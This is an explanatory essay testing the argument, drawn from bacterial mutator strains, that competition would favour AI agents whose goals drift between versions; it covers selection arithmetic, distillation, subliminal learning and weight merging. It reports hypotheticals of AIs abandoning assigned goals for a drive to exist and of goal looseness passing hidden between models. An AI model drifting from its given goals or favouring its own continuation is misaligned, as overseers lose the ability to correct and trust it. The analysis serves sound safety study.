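# Would competition favor AI agents that vary over exact copies? The mutator analogy and its limits

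## Mutators in bacteria and the argument drawn from them about AI

A mutator is a strain of bacteria or other microbe that mutates unusually fast, usually because a gene that repairs copying errors in its DNA has broken. In laboratory cultures and in some long-lasting infections, mutators sometimes outcompete strains that copy their DNA accurately, even though most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Some people infer that AI agents whose goals vary from one version to the next would likewise displace agents that pass on their goals unchanged. If they are right, reliably keeping the goals its makers gave it puts an AI at a disadvantage.

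### Copying errors and the strains that make more of them

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA, a sequence of several million chemical letters, and splitting in two. A mutation is a change in that sequence that the cell's descendants inherit. Many mutations arise when the enzyme that copies DNA makes a mistake and the cell's repair system fails to correct it. In *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate reveals the origin and dynamics*, Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024) tracked these errors in *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. They put a fluorescent tag on one of the repair proteins and filmed the cells growing in single file, so that a glowing spot marked each error the repair system had detected. The spot lasted about 40 seconds if repair worked, but if repair failed it stayed for about 26 minutes, roughly the time a cell takes to double, until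 the next round of copying made the error permanent. Only about 1% of spots lasted that long, which comes to 0.0014 mutations per generation, or about one every 700 generations.

Copying fidelity, the share of DNA letters copied correctly, is high in bacteria because two checks follow one another. The copying enzyme proofreads its own work, and then a second system, mismatch repair, looks for mispaired letters. *Mutators Enhance Adaptive Micro-Evolution in Pathogenic Microbes* (Boyce, 2022) puts the combined error rate at about one per ten billion letters. When a mismatch repair gene breaks (usually *mutS* in most species), the cell's mutation rate rises about a hundredfold, and its descendants form a mutator strain. *E. coli* that lose proofreading altogether mutate 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as normal, which is more than a cell with one copy of each gene can survive.

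Whether a mutator strain spreads depends on selection. The fitness of a type is the rate at which it leaves copies, and a lineage is an ancestor and all its descendants. Selection occurs when lineages of different fitness grow side by side. Small differences in fitness add up quickly. If two strains start at equal numbers and grow unchecked for a day, one that doubles every 25 minutes will outnumber one that doubles every 26 minutes by more than four to one.

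A broken repair gene usually does not help the cell that carries it feed, divide or withstand an antibiotic. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* credits the geneticist A. H. Sturtevant with distinguishing direct selection on the mutation rate, which would act through such benefits, from indirect selection, which acts through the other mutations that come to be carried alongside the gene. Most theory deals with indirect selection because there is no significant evidence for the direct kind. Zhang (2023), in *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?*, uses the term second-order selection, because a gene that alters the mutation rate affects the fitness of its carrier's offspring but not the carrier's own.

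Suppose one cell in a thousand in a culture is a mutator, and someone adds an antibiotic that only cells with one particular mutation can survive. Each mutator is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce that mutation, so the first resistant cell has about a 9% chance of being a mutator. If it is one, its descendants take over, and all of them carry the broken repair gene, because a dividing bacterium passes on all its DNA together. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A feature spreads because it is linked to a beneficial one, meaning that the two tend to be inherited together. Theory and experiments both support this explanation for the rise of mutators, according to *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* (Couce, Guelfo and Blázquez, 2013).

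The broken gene is also linked to all the harmful mutations it has caused, and the fitness a lineage loses to these is its mutation load. *Escherichia coli with a Tunable Point Mutation Rate for Evolution Experiments* (Sherer and Kuhlman, 2020) states that linkage to beneficial mutations selects for higher mutation rates, while linkage to harmful ones selects for lower rates. Which effect is larger depends on what mutations are available and how much each one helps or hurts.

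### What counts as a copy of an AI agent

An AI agent here means a program that carries out tasks over many steps, today usually with a large language model at its core. The model's abilities and tendencies depend mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored as a file. "Copying" such an agent can mean two different things.

The first is duplicating the file. Computers correct stray errors in stored data, so the duplicate is for practical purposes identical, and so is a duplicate of the duplicate. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model which reproduces only this way replicates but does not evolve, because selection has no differences to act on.

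The other is making a successor by training the model further, training a new model on the old one's output, or redesigning the program around it. This does introduce differences. Hintze built very small language models that only write out the text of a program, which in turn trains the next model to write out the same text. In each of three generations, Hintze drew 20 offspring texts, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, since almost any error in program code breaks it. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer copies but never executes, so that some errors would be harmless. In one descendant the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. This is a true heritable mutation, though in a toy system trained only on its own text.

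The losses were much larger with a real pretrained model. Hintze trained a new network from scratch on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest such models available. After two billion tokens (word fragments), the new network's margin over chance on a set of standard tests was only about a third of Qwen's.

Developers mostly make successors by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model's weights on new data. They seldom teach one from scratch like this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the family tree that fine-tuning produces. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model is made by fine-tuning its single parent on the data for one task. Many such trees exist. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where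 developers share them. One family, descended from a model by IBM, had 147 members over five generations. Of the IBM model's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations, which store the same weights at lower precision and so are close to plain copies. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tunes.

Laufer and colleagues also found that models in the same family resemble one another more than randomly chosen models do. They compared the models' published descriptions, which include entries such as licence and language, so the finding shows that models inherit some traits but not whether they inherit anything like a goal.

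For now, people make most of the decisions in this process, but models are taking on more of it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that models generate training data, evaluate intermediate versions and steer training runs, and that a successor may inherit its predecessor's objective and preferences. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) matches the biological terms to AI ones. A generation is one cycle of improvement, and the offspring are the modified models or agents it produces. By extension, a lineage is a model or agent with all the versions and copies derived from it. Its fitness is how much use, computing power or further copying its success brings.

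### Variation in goals and variation in abilities

A successor can differ from its predecessor in its abilities or its goals. For example, a coding agent's goal might be to write software that does what its users ask. One successor might handle larger projects and know a new programming language but keep the same goal. Another might have the same skills but aim to gain as many users as possible, writing what they ask for only when that serves the new goal. A single round of training might change both abilities and goals.

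A faithful agent is one whose copies and successors keep its goals, whether or not their abilities change. A variable agent is one whose copies and successors have different goals from its own. A locked copy produces only exact copies of itself, so both its goals and its abilities stay fixed. In the argument from mutators, the variable agent corresponds to the mutator strain of bacteria, and the faithful agent to the accurate strain.

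### The argument in five premises

A commenter called mwengler stated the argument's conclusion plainly on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The comment appeared below Anthony Berglas's essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward, holds that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a very intelligent machine might want to help humanity or might want to make paper clips. The commenter found it "almost self-evident that AGI that have value drift will have a survival advantage". AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and value drift is change in an agent's goals over time. The commenter expected such AIs to make many copies of themselves with differing values, and the fitter copies to spread theirs. In the commenter's view, an AI would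 have to change its values to keep up with its rivals, which would be evolving too.

The comment does not mention mutators. What mutators contribute is a real case in which a tendency to vary, useless in itself, spreads through the improvements it happens to produce. To get from that case to the commenter's conclusion takes five premises:

1. Competing AI agents form lineages that vary and undergo selection.
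2. Conditions change, so lineages have to adapt.
3. Adaptation needs inherited variation.
4. The tendency to vary stays attached to the improvements it yields.
5. The variation that helps includes variation in goals.

Therefore variable agents displace faithful ones.

Premise 1 is that the general conditions for natural selection apply to AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that they would. Developers and customers choose many of the AI models that spread, whereas no one chooses which bacteria in a flask divide. The section "Who decides which AIs are copied, and where mutator conditions still hold" examines how far the premise holds despite that difference.

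Some arithmetic from Lo and Zhao shows why a change in conditions (premise 2) matters so much to a lineage that stays as it was. In their model the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and each individual takes one of two actions. Only those whose action suits the state reproduce. If the first state comes up with probability p, a lineage grows fastest over the long run when a fraction p of its members take the first action, since a lineage that bets everything on one action dies out as soon as the other state arrives. A lineage in which a fraction f take it instead loses, in average logarithmic growth per generation,

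p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose a lineage has settled at f = 0.9 because p was 0.9, and p then falls to 0.5. The loss is about 0.51 per generation, which means the lineage typically shrinks by a factor of 5/3 each generation relative to a rival that suits the new conditions. After ten generations it is about 165 times smaller than if it had kept pace. If p had not changed, the lineage would have lost nothing by keeping f at 0.9. "The conditions under which mutators win in bacteria" covers how much change mutators need, and "When exact copies take over in a model of self-designing AI" covers the same question for AI.

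A bacterium cannot study an antibiotic and work out a defence. For a lineage to gain resistance by mutation, some cell must be born with the right mutation, and mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Premise 3 extends this dependence on inherited differences to AI lineages. The premise is tested against planned successors in "Blind variation compared with design and testing", and against agents that adapt without making a successor in "Learning as a substitute for inherited variation".

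In mutators, premise 4 holds almost automatically. The broken repair gene and the useful mutation sit in the same DNA, and as long as bacteria do not exchange genes, other bacteria cannot get the mutation without the broken gene. For AI, the premise requires that whatever makes an agent loose about its goals is passed on together with the skill or strategy that the looseness led to, and that rivals cannot simply copy the skill. "Does an improvement stay with the lineage that found it?" discusses this.

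Bacteria have no goals in the relevant sense, so support for premise 5 has to come from elsewhere. In a thought experiment by Berglas, several superintelligent AIs make paper clips until a random error leaves one of them with only a drive to exist. It no longer uses resources to make paper clips, so over time it becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, makes the related claim that among competing agents that improve themselves, goals pursued by gaining intelligence and keeping options open have "a systematic Darwinian advantage" over goals that are not. Both claims are about which goals would win. The argument from mutators also requires that lineages that keep changing their goals would win, and that the useful changes are out of reach for an agent that alters only its abilities. "Can an AI's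 abilities change while its goals stay fixed?" examines the second requirement, and "Would changed goals help an AI compete?" examines whether new goals bring any advantage.

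## The conditions under which mutators win in bacteria

Mutators are uncommon outside the laboratory. *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli* (Chao and Cox, 1983) cites two surveys of bacteria from nature, which found four mutators among 110 isolates and one among 408. Strains that can take over a laboratory culture in a few weeks must therefore lose most of the time elsewhere. How far the comparison with AI holds depends on which conditions let mutators win.

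### How a broken repair gene spreads

A large population always contains some mutators, because a repair gene can break in many ways. Good estimates come from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), in which Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* since 1988. According to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*, between one cell in a million and one in 100,000 loses a repair gene each generation. The strain that founded the experiment makes about 0.0005 single-letter mutations per cell per generation. A strain that mutates 100 times as fast makes 0.05, so about 95 of every 100 offspring still have no new mutation, and only some of the other five are worse off. The project estimates the mutator's disadvantage at about 1% per generation. Dividing the rate at which mutators appear by the rate at which selection removes them gives their usual frequency, between one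 cell in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

Now suppose that some mutation would make these cells grow faster and that no cell has it yet. If mutators make up a fraction x of the population and mutate m times as fast as normal cells, their share of new beneficial mutations is

m · x / (m · x + 1 − x).

With x = 0.001 and m = 100, this gives the 9% from the earlier antibiotic example, about 90 times the mutators' share of the population. Normal cells produce the other 91%.

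Suppose the improvement speeds growth by 10% and arises in a mutator. Allowing for the 1% handicap, the mutator's descendants gain about 9% per generation on all other cells and grow from one cell in ten million to half the population in roughly 190 generations. If the improvement arises in a normal cell instead, that cell's descendants crowd out all other cells, including the existing mutators, and new mutators have to arise among those descendants.

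A 9% chance per takeover can be enough for mutators, because an adapting population goes through many takeovers and a mutator lineage has to win only one. If mutators are back at one in 1,000 before each takeover, the chance that a mutator has won at least once passes 50% at the eighth. The LTEE project's own example assumes that mutators are half as common, so they produce about 5% of the improvements and need 14 takeovers to reach the same odds. The mutators' advantage also grows as they become more common. At 1% of the population they produce half of all new improvements, and at 50% they produce about a hundred for every one that arises in a normal cell.

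The LTEE populations behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. In 1997 Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported that strains that mutated at roughly a hundred times the normal rate had arisen and spread in three of the twelve populations. In lecture slides from 2017, Sniegowski dated their appearance to about generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000, mutators that had arisen spontaneously had taken over six of the twelve.

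The handicap remains after the takeover, and it matters more as the population adapts. Early improvements are so large that a 1% handicap hardly slows them, but later ones are smaller, and eventually a mutation that only reduces the handicap helps about as much as any other still available. Wielgoss and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, traced this in one LTEE population. A broken *mutT* gene had raised its mutation rate about 150-fold. Later, two separate lineages each acquired a mutation in another gene, *mutY*, that cut the rate by 40–60%, and both spread.

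Neither lineage returned to the original rate. The LTEE project's explanation is that halving a hundredfold mutation rate recovers half of the 1% fitness loss and still lets a cell acquire beneficial mutations 50 times as fast as a normal cell. Restoring the original rate recovers only another half a percent and removes nearly all of the cell's supply of new mutations. As long as some beneficial mutations remain available, selection is likely to lower the rate in stages.

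### Do the extra mutations cause the advantage?

A mutator might win for a reason other than its higher mutation rate, such as growing slightly faster to begin with. Experiments before 1983 had shown mutators beating normal strains without ruling this out. Chao and Cox put a *mutT* mutator and an otherwise nearly identical normal strain into eleven chemostats, vessels with a steady inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow, where the cells compete for a limited supply of sugar. They varied the starting ratio, down to about one mutator per million normal cells.

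For the first several dozen generations, the ratio of the two strains barely changed in any vessel, so neither had a measurable built-in advantage. Then one strain began to displace the other at about 16% per generation. The mutator rose after about 60 generations in the seven vessels that started with more than about 7 mutators per 100,000 normal cells, and the normal strain rose after about 85 generations in the four that started with a lower ratio. This lag is the time the first improved cells need to multiply within their own strain.

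From these lags, Chao and Cox estimated how many improved cells each strain contained at the start: roughly one per 300,000 mutators and one per 50 million normal cells. Each vessel held about 12 billion cells, so the mutators would on average include fewer than one improved cell if they started at less than about 3 per 100,000 cells, which is close to the observed cut-off. The mutator produced the same kind of improvement as the normal strain but more often, and the improved cells from both strains had about the same advantage.

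Selection can favour mutators even when they are rare, as Raynes and Weinreich (2019) showed in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*. They simulated populations of ten million cells, with mutators that mutated 100 times as fast as other cells, and ran each starting frequency at least 100,000 times. Each mutator had a 0.00056 chance of founding the lineage that took over, however many other mutators there were. A gene with no effect would have a chance of one in ten million, so selection favoured mutators at every frequency. But a lone mutator still failed more than 99.9% of the time, and mutators usually took over only when there were at least about 1,800 of them at the start. An experimenter who runs a vessel or two at each ratio sees only the usual result, which is why many biologists mistook the cut-off in experiments for evidence that selection favours mutators only when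 they are common enough.

When improvements are easy to find, a mutator can gain ground in a chemostat without taking over. Chao and Cox consider a vessel that starts with one mutator per 1,000 normal cells. They estimate that it contains about 40 improved mutators and 200 improved normal cells. As both groups multiply, the ratio should settle at about one mutator to five normal cells. That is a 200-fold gain for the mutator, and a second improvement would put it well ahead. But when normal cells find the same improvements, the mutator gains ground only by finding them more often. Some of their vessels did level off in this way, though bacteria growing on the vessel walls could have produced the same pattern.

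### What recombination does to the link

Recombination, the mixing of inherited material from different lineages, can separate an improvement from the broken repair gene that produced it.

Take organisms that mate every generation, and suppose that the broken repair gene and the beneficial mutation sit on different chromosomes. Each offspring draws each of the two genes at random from one parent or the other. Half the time both come from the same parent, and any association between them survives. The rest of the time they come from different parents, and the association disappears. So if D measures how much more often the two occur together than their separate frequencies would predict, then after t generations

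D(t) = D(0) · (1/2)^t.

After ten generations, about a thousandth of the original association remains, but a mutation with a 10% advantage needs well over a hundred generations to take over a large population. The broken gene gains 0.1 of an extra copy from the mutation in the first generation. Each later gain is 0.55 times the previous one, because the improved cells grow by a factor of 1.1 while half of them lose the broken gene. The gains total about 0.22 of a copy. In an asexual population, the same mutation would have carried the broken gene into every cell.

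In a freely mating population, new harmful mutations also separate from the broken gene that caused them, but they arise far more often than beneficial ones, and each reduces the gene's spread before they separate. The mutator is therefore held back by its harmful mutations and gains almost nothing from its beneficial ones.

Yeast can reproduce sexually or asexually, so the two can be compared directly. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* reports an experiment that began with equal numbers of normal cells and mutators, which lacked a mismatch repair gene and mutated about 60 times as fast. In ten asexual populations whose cells had two copies of each gene, the mutators always became more common, and after 150 generations they had nearly taken over seven of the populations. They declined in all the sexual populations, which mated after every three days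 of growth.

This matches what the arithmetic predicts, but a third group in the experiment complicates the result. The mutator also declined in all ten asexual populations whose cells had only one copy of each gene. In a cell with two copies, an intact copy usually compensates for a damaged one, but in a cell with one copy a harmful mutation takes effect at once. The sexual yeast passed through a single-copy stage every time they mated, so they differed from the asexual populations where the mutator succeeded in that stage as well as in recombination. The immediate effect of harmful mutations was enough by itself to explain their mutators' decline. The experiment did not establish whether losing the repair gene also harmed the cells directly. In later work on a mutator strain, Galeota-Sprung (2020), in *The Evolution of Genetic Systems*, found that harmful and lethal mutations accounted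 for the strain's entire fitness disadvantage. The case against mutators under recombination still rests more on the arithmetic than on this experiment.

Bacteria take up genes from their neighbours, a process called horizontal transfer, although they do not mate. The yeast study cites estimates that genes acquired this way make up 1.6% to 32.6% of some bacterial genomes, and suggests that this exchange may help keep mutators rare in nature.

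### How many competitors there are

Population size can determine whether selection favors or opposes mutators. Raynes, Wylie and colleagues (2018) explain why with a short calculation in *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size*. In a small population, a mutator's fate depends on whether its first mutation that affects fitness is beneficial or harmful. If harmful mutations are 100 times as common as beneficial ones, the chance that a beneficial one comes first is about 1 in 100. Even with a 10% advantage, a cell's lineage has only about an 18% chance of surviving the early stage, when its descendants are few and can die out by chance. The chance of both is therefore about 1 in 550.

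A gene with no effect can also take over a population of N individuals by luck, with a chance of 1 in N. So a mutator is more likely to take over than such a gene only if N is above about 550. In smaller populations it is less likely to, because beneficial mutations are too rare to offset the harmful ones that keep arising.

Raynes and colleagues tested this in yeast, using a mutator strain with 20 times the normal strain's mutation rate. They mixed the two strains in about equal numbers and regularly moved a small sample of each culture to fresh medium. The sample size set the effective population size. The results after 225 to 250 generations were as follows.

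| Cells moved at each transfer | Competitions | Mutator won | Mutator lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 | 89 |
| about 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 | 39 |
| about 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 | 12 |

In the large populations, every winning mutator that the researchers measured grew faster than its ancestor, as expected if beneficial mutations had helped it win. In the small populations, some winning mutators were no better than their ancestors and had won by chance. Most of the normal strains that won in small populations had not improved either, but they outlasted mutators that were accumulating harmful mutations.

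This experiment is the largest, with more than 800 competitions, and may also help explain why mutators are rare in nature. Natural populations are often large in total but divided into small groups, for example when a few bacteria pass from one host to the next.

### How much room for improvement mutators need

Giraud and colleagues (2001), in *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates*, followed *E. coli* with a broken *mutS* gene as it colonised the guts of mice. The mutators had an advantage at first because they adapted faster, but lost it once they had adapted. Weitzman (2001), in *Benefits of mutation*, reports that counts of bacteria in the mice's droppings showed the advantage within the first two weeks. The mutators also accumulated mutations that were harmless in the mouse gut but often harmful in other environments, and they competed less well than before when they had to spread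 to new mice and colonise them. The harm from such mutations can therefore go unnoticed until conditions change.

The harm from a high mutation rate does not always appear quickly. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* followed *E. coli* in four mice for 190 days, or about 3,600 generations. Strains that mutated about 1,000 times as fast as normal arose and lived alongside slower-mutating ones for more than 1,000 generations, with very little sign of harm from accumulated mutations.

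Repeated change in the environment can keep mutators ahead, because each change makes the population poorly adapted again. Chao and Cox describe a model by the biologist Egbert Leigh in which the most successful mutation rate is the one that gains most after each change, net of what it loses while waiting for the next. The numbers above give a rough idea of how often that has to be. Suppose a strain that mutates m times as fast has m times as many improved cells ready when conditions change, so that its ratio to the normal strain rises m-fold. If its handicap grows in proportion to its mutation rate, reaching 1% at a hundredfold, then with T generations between changes its net gain per change, on a logarithmic scale, is

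log(m) − 0.0001 · (m − 1) · T.

For a hundredfold mutator, this is positive only if changes come more often than about every 465 generations. The best value of m is 10,000 / T, so a hundredfold rate does best when changes come every 100 generations, a tenfold rate when they come every 1,000, and the normal rate when they come every 10,000. This assumes that both strains are numerous enough to already include some improved cells at each change.

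Mutators can also win in a constant environment. Conditions in the LTEE are constant, but mutators took over in half of its populations because the bacteria were so far from perfectly adapted to their flasks that improvements kept appearing for tens of thousands of generations. Whether mutators win depends on how much room for improvement is left, and a change in conditions is one way to create more.

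*Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that *E. coli* evolved high mutation rates as they adapted to rising concentrations of ethanol. When the concentration stayed constant for a while, their mutation rate soon fell. The broken DNA repair genes had not reverted, so other mutations had probably compensated for the defect.

A higher mutation rate does not always speed adaptation, even where there is much to gain. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, grew strains with four different mutation rates, up to 100 times normal, for 3,000 generations. Adaptation was most limited in the strain that mutated fastest. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* describes 900 days of evolution at about 140 times the normal rate, and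 its results do not support the idea that higher rates speed adaptation either. The mutators' DNA changed faster, but largely because mutations spread through linkage to other mutations. Harmful mutations can spread through linkage to a good mutation, just as a broken repair gene can.

### A checklist of conditions

Mutators tend to win when six conditions hold together.

1. **Beneficial variants are scarce.** If they are common, the accurate strain finds them too, and the mutator gains ground slowly or not at all while still paying for its errors. If they are so scarce that the population hardly ever produces one, the load decides the outcome, as in the smallest yeast populations.

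2. **Linkage is tight.** Otherwise the improvement spreads without the broken repair gene, and the mutator keeps only the load. "Does an improvement stay with the lineage that found it?" asks whether this condition holds for AI.

3. **Variation is blind and spread across the genome.** A mutator damages genes that were working well in order to change the few that were not. If a lineage could vary only the genes where change is useful, it would get the improvements without most of the load, and a general loss of repair would put it at a disadvantage. Some disease-causing bacteria come close to this. Repeated stretches of DNA in the genes for their surface molecules mutate very often, while the rest of the genome stays accurate. For AI, "Blind variation compared with design and testing" deals with the blindness, and "Can an AI's abilities change while its goals stay fixed?" with whether change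 can be confined to some parts of an agent.

4. **No faster route to adaptation exists.** When *E. coli* runs out of glucose and finds lactose, it switches on genes for digesting lactose within minutes, with no mutation at all. A bacterium can also receive a working resistance gene from a neighbour. Cells with such a route can be far ahead before the first useful mutation arises, and a high mutation rate then adds little but errors. "Learning as a substitute for inherited variation" considers the equivalent in AI.

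5. **The mutator is common enough to find an improvement first.** A rare mutator usually dies out when a normal cell makes the next improvement. Each mutator's own chance is no worse than if there were many, so mutators that keep arising in a large population can still succeed eventually.

6. **The population is poorly adapted.** Once the large improvements are gone, a lower mutation rate becomes one of the best improvements left, and selection begins to undo the mutator's success. "When exact copies take over in a model of self-designing AI" examines a similar turning point in a model of AI.

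## Does an improvement stay with the lineage that found it?

In an asexual culture of bacteria, an improvement passes only to descendants of the cell where it arose, and they inherit the broken repair gene along with it. AI developers can often take one piece of a rival's work without the rest. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether rivals can get an improvement without descending from the agent that found it and, independently, on whether that agent's looseness about goals comes with the improvement.

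Suppose one version of a variable coding agent finds a better way to divide a large job among many copies of itself. If the developer of a faithful rival reads about the technique and adopts it, the improvement spreads outside the lineage without the variable agent's looseness about its goals, so no hitchhiking occurs. If the developer instead downloads the variable agent's weights and builds the rival's next version on them, that version inherits whatever in the weights made the agent loose about its goals. The looseness then hitchhikes with the improvement, the rival's old line ends, and the variable lineage gains a branch.

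The looseness that lets goals change between versions may come from an agent's weights or from how its developer works. An agent might have a trained habit of writing data for its successor without checking what goals the data will teach, and anyone who copied the weights would copy that habit too. But the looseness could also come from a company that never tests whether a new version has the same goals as the last one. Someone who copies that company's model gets the goals of one version but not the company's way of working, so the copier's later versions may keep those goals.

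### Methods, code and tools

Of the ways an improvement can spread, a published method transfers the least from the original agent. A paper on a better training procedure contains no weights, so a developer who applies the procedure to a faithful agent gets the improvement without any of the goals of the agent that first used it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich distinguish this kind of borrowing from inheritance from parents, or vertical transmission. When all transmission is vertical, lines of descent form a branching tree. Features can also pass between branches, either from contemporaries (horizontal transmission) or from older individuals that are not parents (oblique transmission). They expect a lot of this mixing among AI lineages, because companies often sell products that recombine features of earlier ones, including their competitors', despite trade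 secrets and intellectual property law. Open-source releases make the borrowing easier.

They conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. This is too strong as a claim about selection in general. They acknowledge that bacteria swap genes widely, and bacteria still evolve by natural selection. But selection between whole lineages does weaken. When a feature can move between lineages on its own, its success no longer depends on the lineage that first produced it, and that lineage keeps little of the benefit. This matters a great deal for mutators, because a broken repair gene spreads only through the success of its own lineage.

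Horizontal gene transfer works best with plug-and-play functions, which do the same job in a new host as in the old one. Many antibiotic resistance genes work this way. In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe a counterpart in software. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), they argue that a large language model could predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code for it. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they also expect AI systems to preserve and recombine useful changes through merged models and adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that alter a model's behaviour.

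Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry that such borrowing will make AI evolve too fast to control. They may be right about the speed, but borrowing also weakens the case that competition would favor variable agents. An agent that can fetch a working function has less need to find one by chance, and an agent that copies itself exactly can fetch it as easily as one that varies.

Borrowing an improvement also has drawbacks. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) describes gene transfer as both beneficial and risky, because foreign genes can cause problems in the cell that receives them. Similarly, a code module written for one agent may depend on tools that another agent lacks, and the time a developer spends adapting it extends the head start of the lineage that found it.

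### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The copier needs no access to the weights. It sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones.

The student model learns mostly what shows in the answers. A tendency for goals to change from one version to the next appears only when someone compares versions, so answers from a single version show little of it. But that version's goals can show in its answers. If a coding agent writes programs that keep users dependent on it, a student trained on those programs may learn to write the same kind. Distillation can therefore pass on a changed goal without passing on the tendency to change, and a developer who wants a faithful agent would have to screen the answers for signs of that goal.

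Screening may not be enough when the two models share a base model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student fine-tuned from the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from outputs that show no sign of them, such as filtered sequences of numbers. Looseness about goals might also pass undetected between such models. The effect largely disappeared when the base models differed, so it is less of a concern when a company distills a rival's model into one built on a different base.

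In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, breaking the developers' terms of use and getting around regional restrictions through resellers called "transfer stations". According to the agencies, this got the companies frontier models much sooner and more cheaply.

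The companies allegedly took almost nothing but abilities. The agencies list software engineering and mathematics for Moonshot, legal work and agent skills for DeepSeek, and customer service dialogue for Alibaba.

People disagree about how much of this was wrong and how much it mattered. The agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique. Chinese officials defended it as standard practice in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

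Some of the agencies' details also look imprecise. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. It is easier to establish that Chinese developers use distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found developers using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Even if distillation explains only part of China's progress, a company that keeps its weights secret but sells access to its model still lets competitors copy some of its improvements.

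### Merging weights

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one new model, and it is the closest thing in AI to recombination. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* gives a simple version. Two parents descend from the same base model by fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights from a parent's leaves a list of everything that fine-tuning changed, which *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) calls the parent's task vector, τ. The child's weights are then

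child = base + w · τ₁ + (1 − w) · τ₂,

where w is the first parent's share. If fine-tuning raised some weight by 0.04 in one parent and lowered it by 0.02 in the other, an equal merge raises it by 0.01 in the child.

When yeast mate, each gene passes on whole or not at all, so offspring can inherit an improvement without the broken repair gene. In a merge with a single value of w, the child gets the same share of all of a parent's weight changes. If one parent has both a new skill and looser goals, an equal merge passes on half of the weight changes behind each, so it doesn't separate them.

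To separate them, a developer has to mix different parts of the model in different proportions. The method in *Darwin Family* (2026) can set a separate ratio for each block of weights. The one in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) searches for the best points to switch from one parent's weights to the other's, which is closer to how chromosomes recombine. Both generate many candidate mixtures and keep those that score well.

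The test determines what survives such a search. *Model Merging* (2026) used one to produce four models that could do mathematics in Japanese, Romanian, German and Dutch. It scored candidates on translated maths problems, checking that the final number was right and that the answer was in the right language. This test favours mixtures that keep the weights used for maths. It neither favours nor opposes looser goals, which would be carried over only if they happened to depend on the same weights. A developer who also tested candidates for their goals could remove the looser ones on purpose, whereas bacteria that exchange genes separate good genes from bad only by chance and selection.

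Merging two models can produce an ability that neither parent had. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a merge of a Japanese language model with a model specialised in mathematics. The merged model reached top performance on mathematical reasoning in Japanese.

One reason is that most of the weight changes made in fine-tuning are redundant. *EvoPref* (2026) puts the share at 90–99% for language models, citing work on a method called Drop And REscale. If a developer discards a random 90% of the changes in each of two parents, only about 1% of the weights still carry changes from both, so the parents seldom interfere with each other. Discarding 99% reduces the overlap to about one weight in 10,000. But the same redundancy may make it harder to separate a skill from a goal. A skill that survives the random loss of 90% of the changes must be spread over many weights,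 and a change of goal from the same round of training could be spread just as widely.

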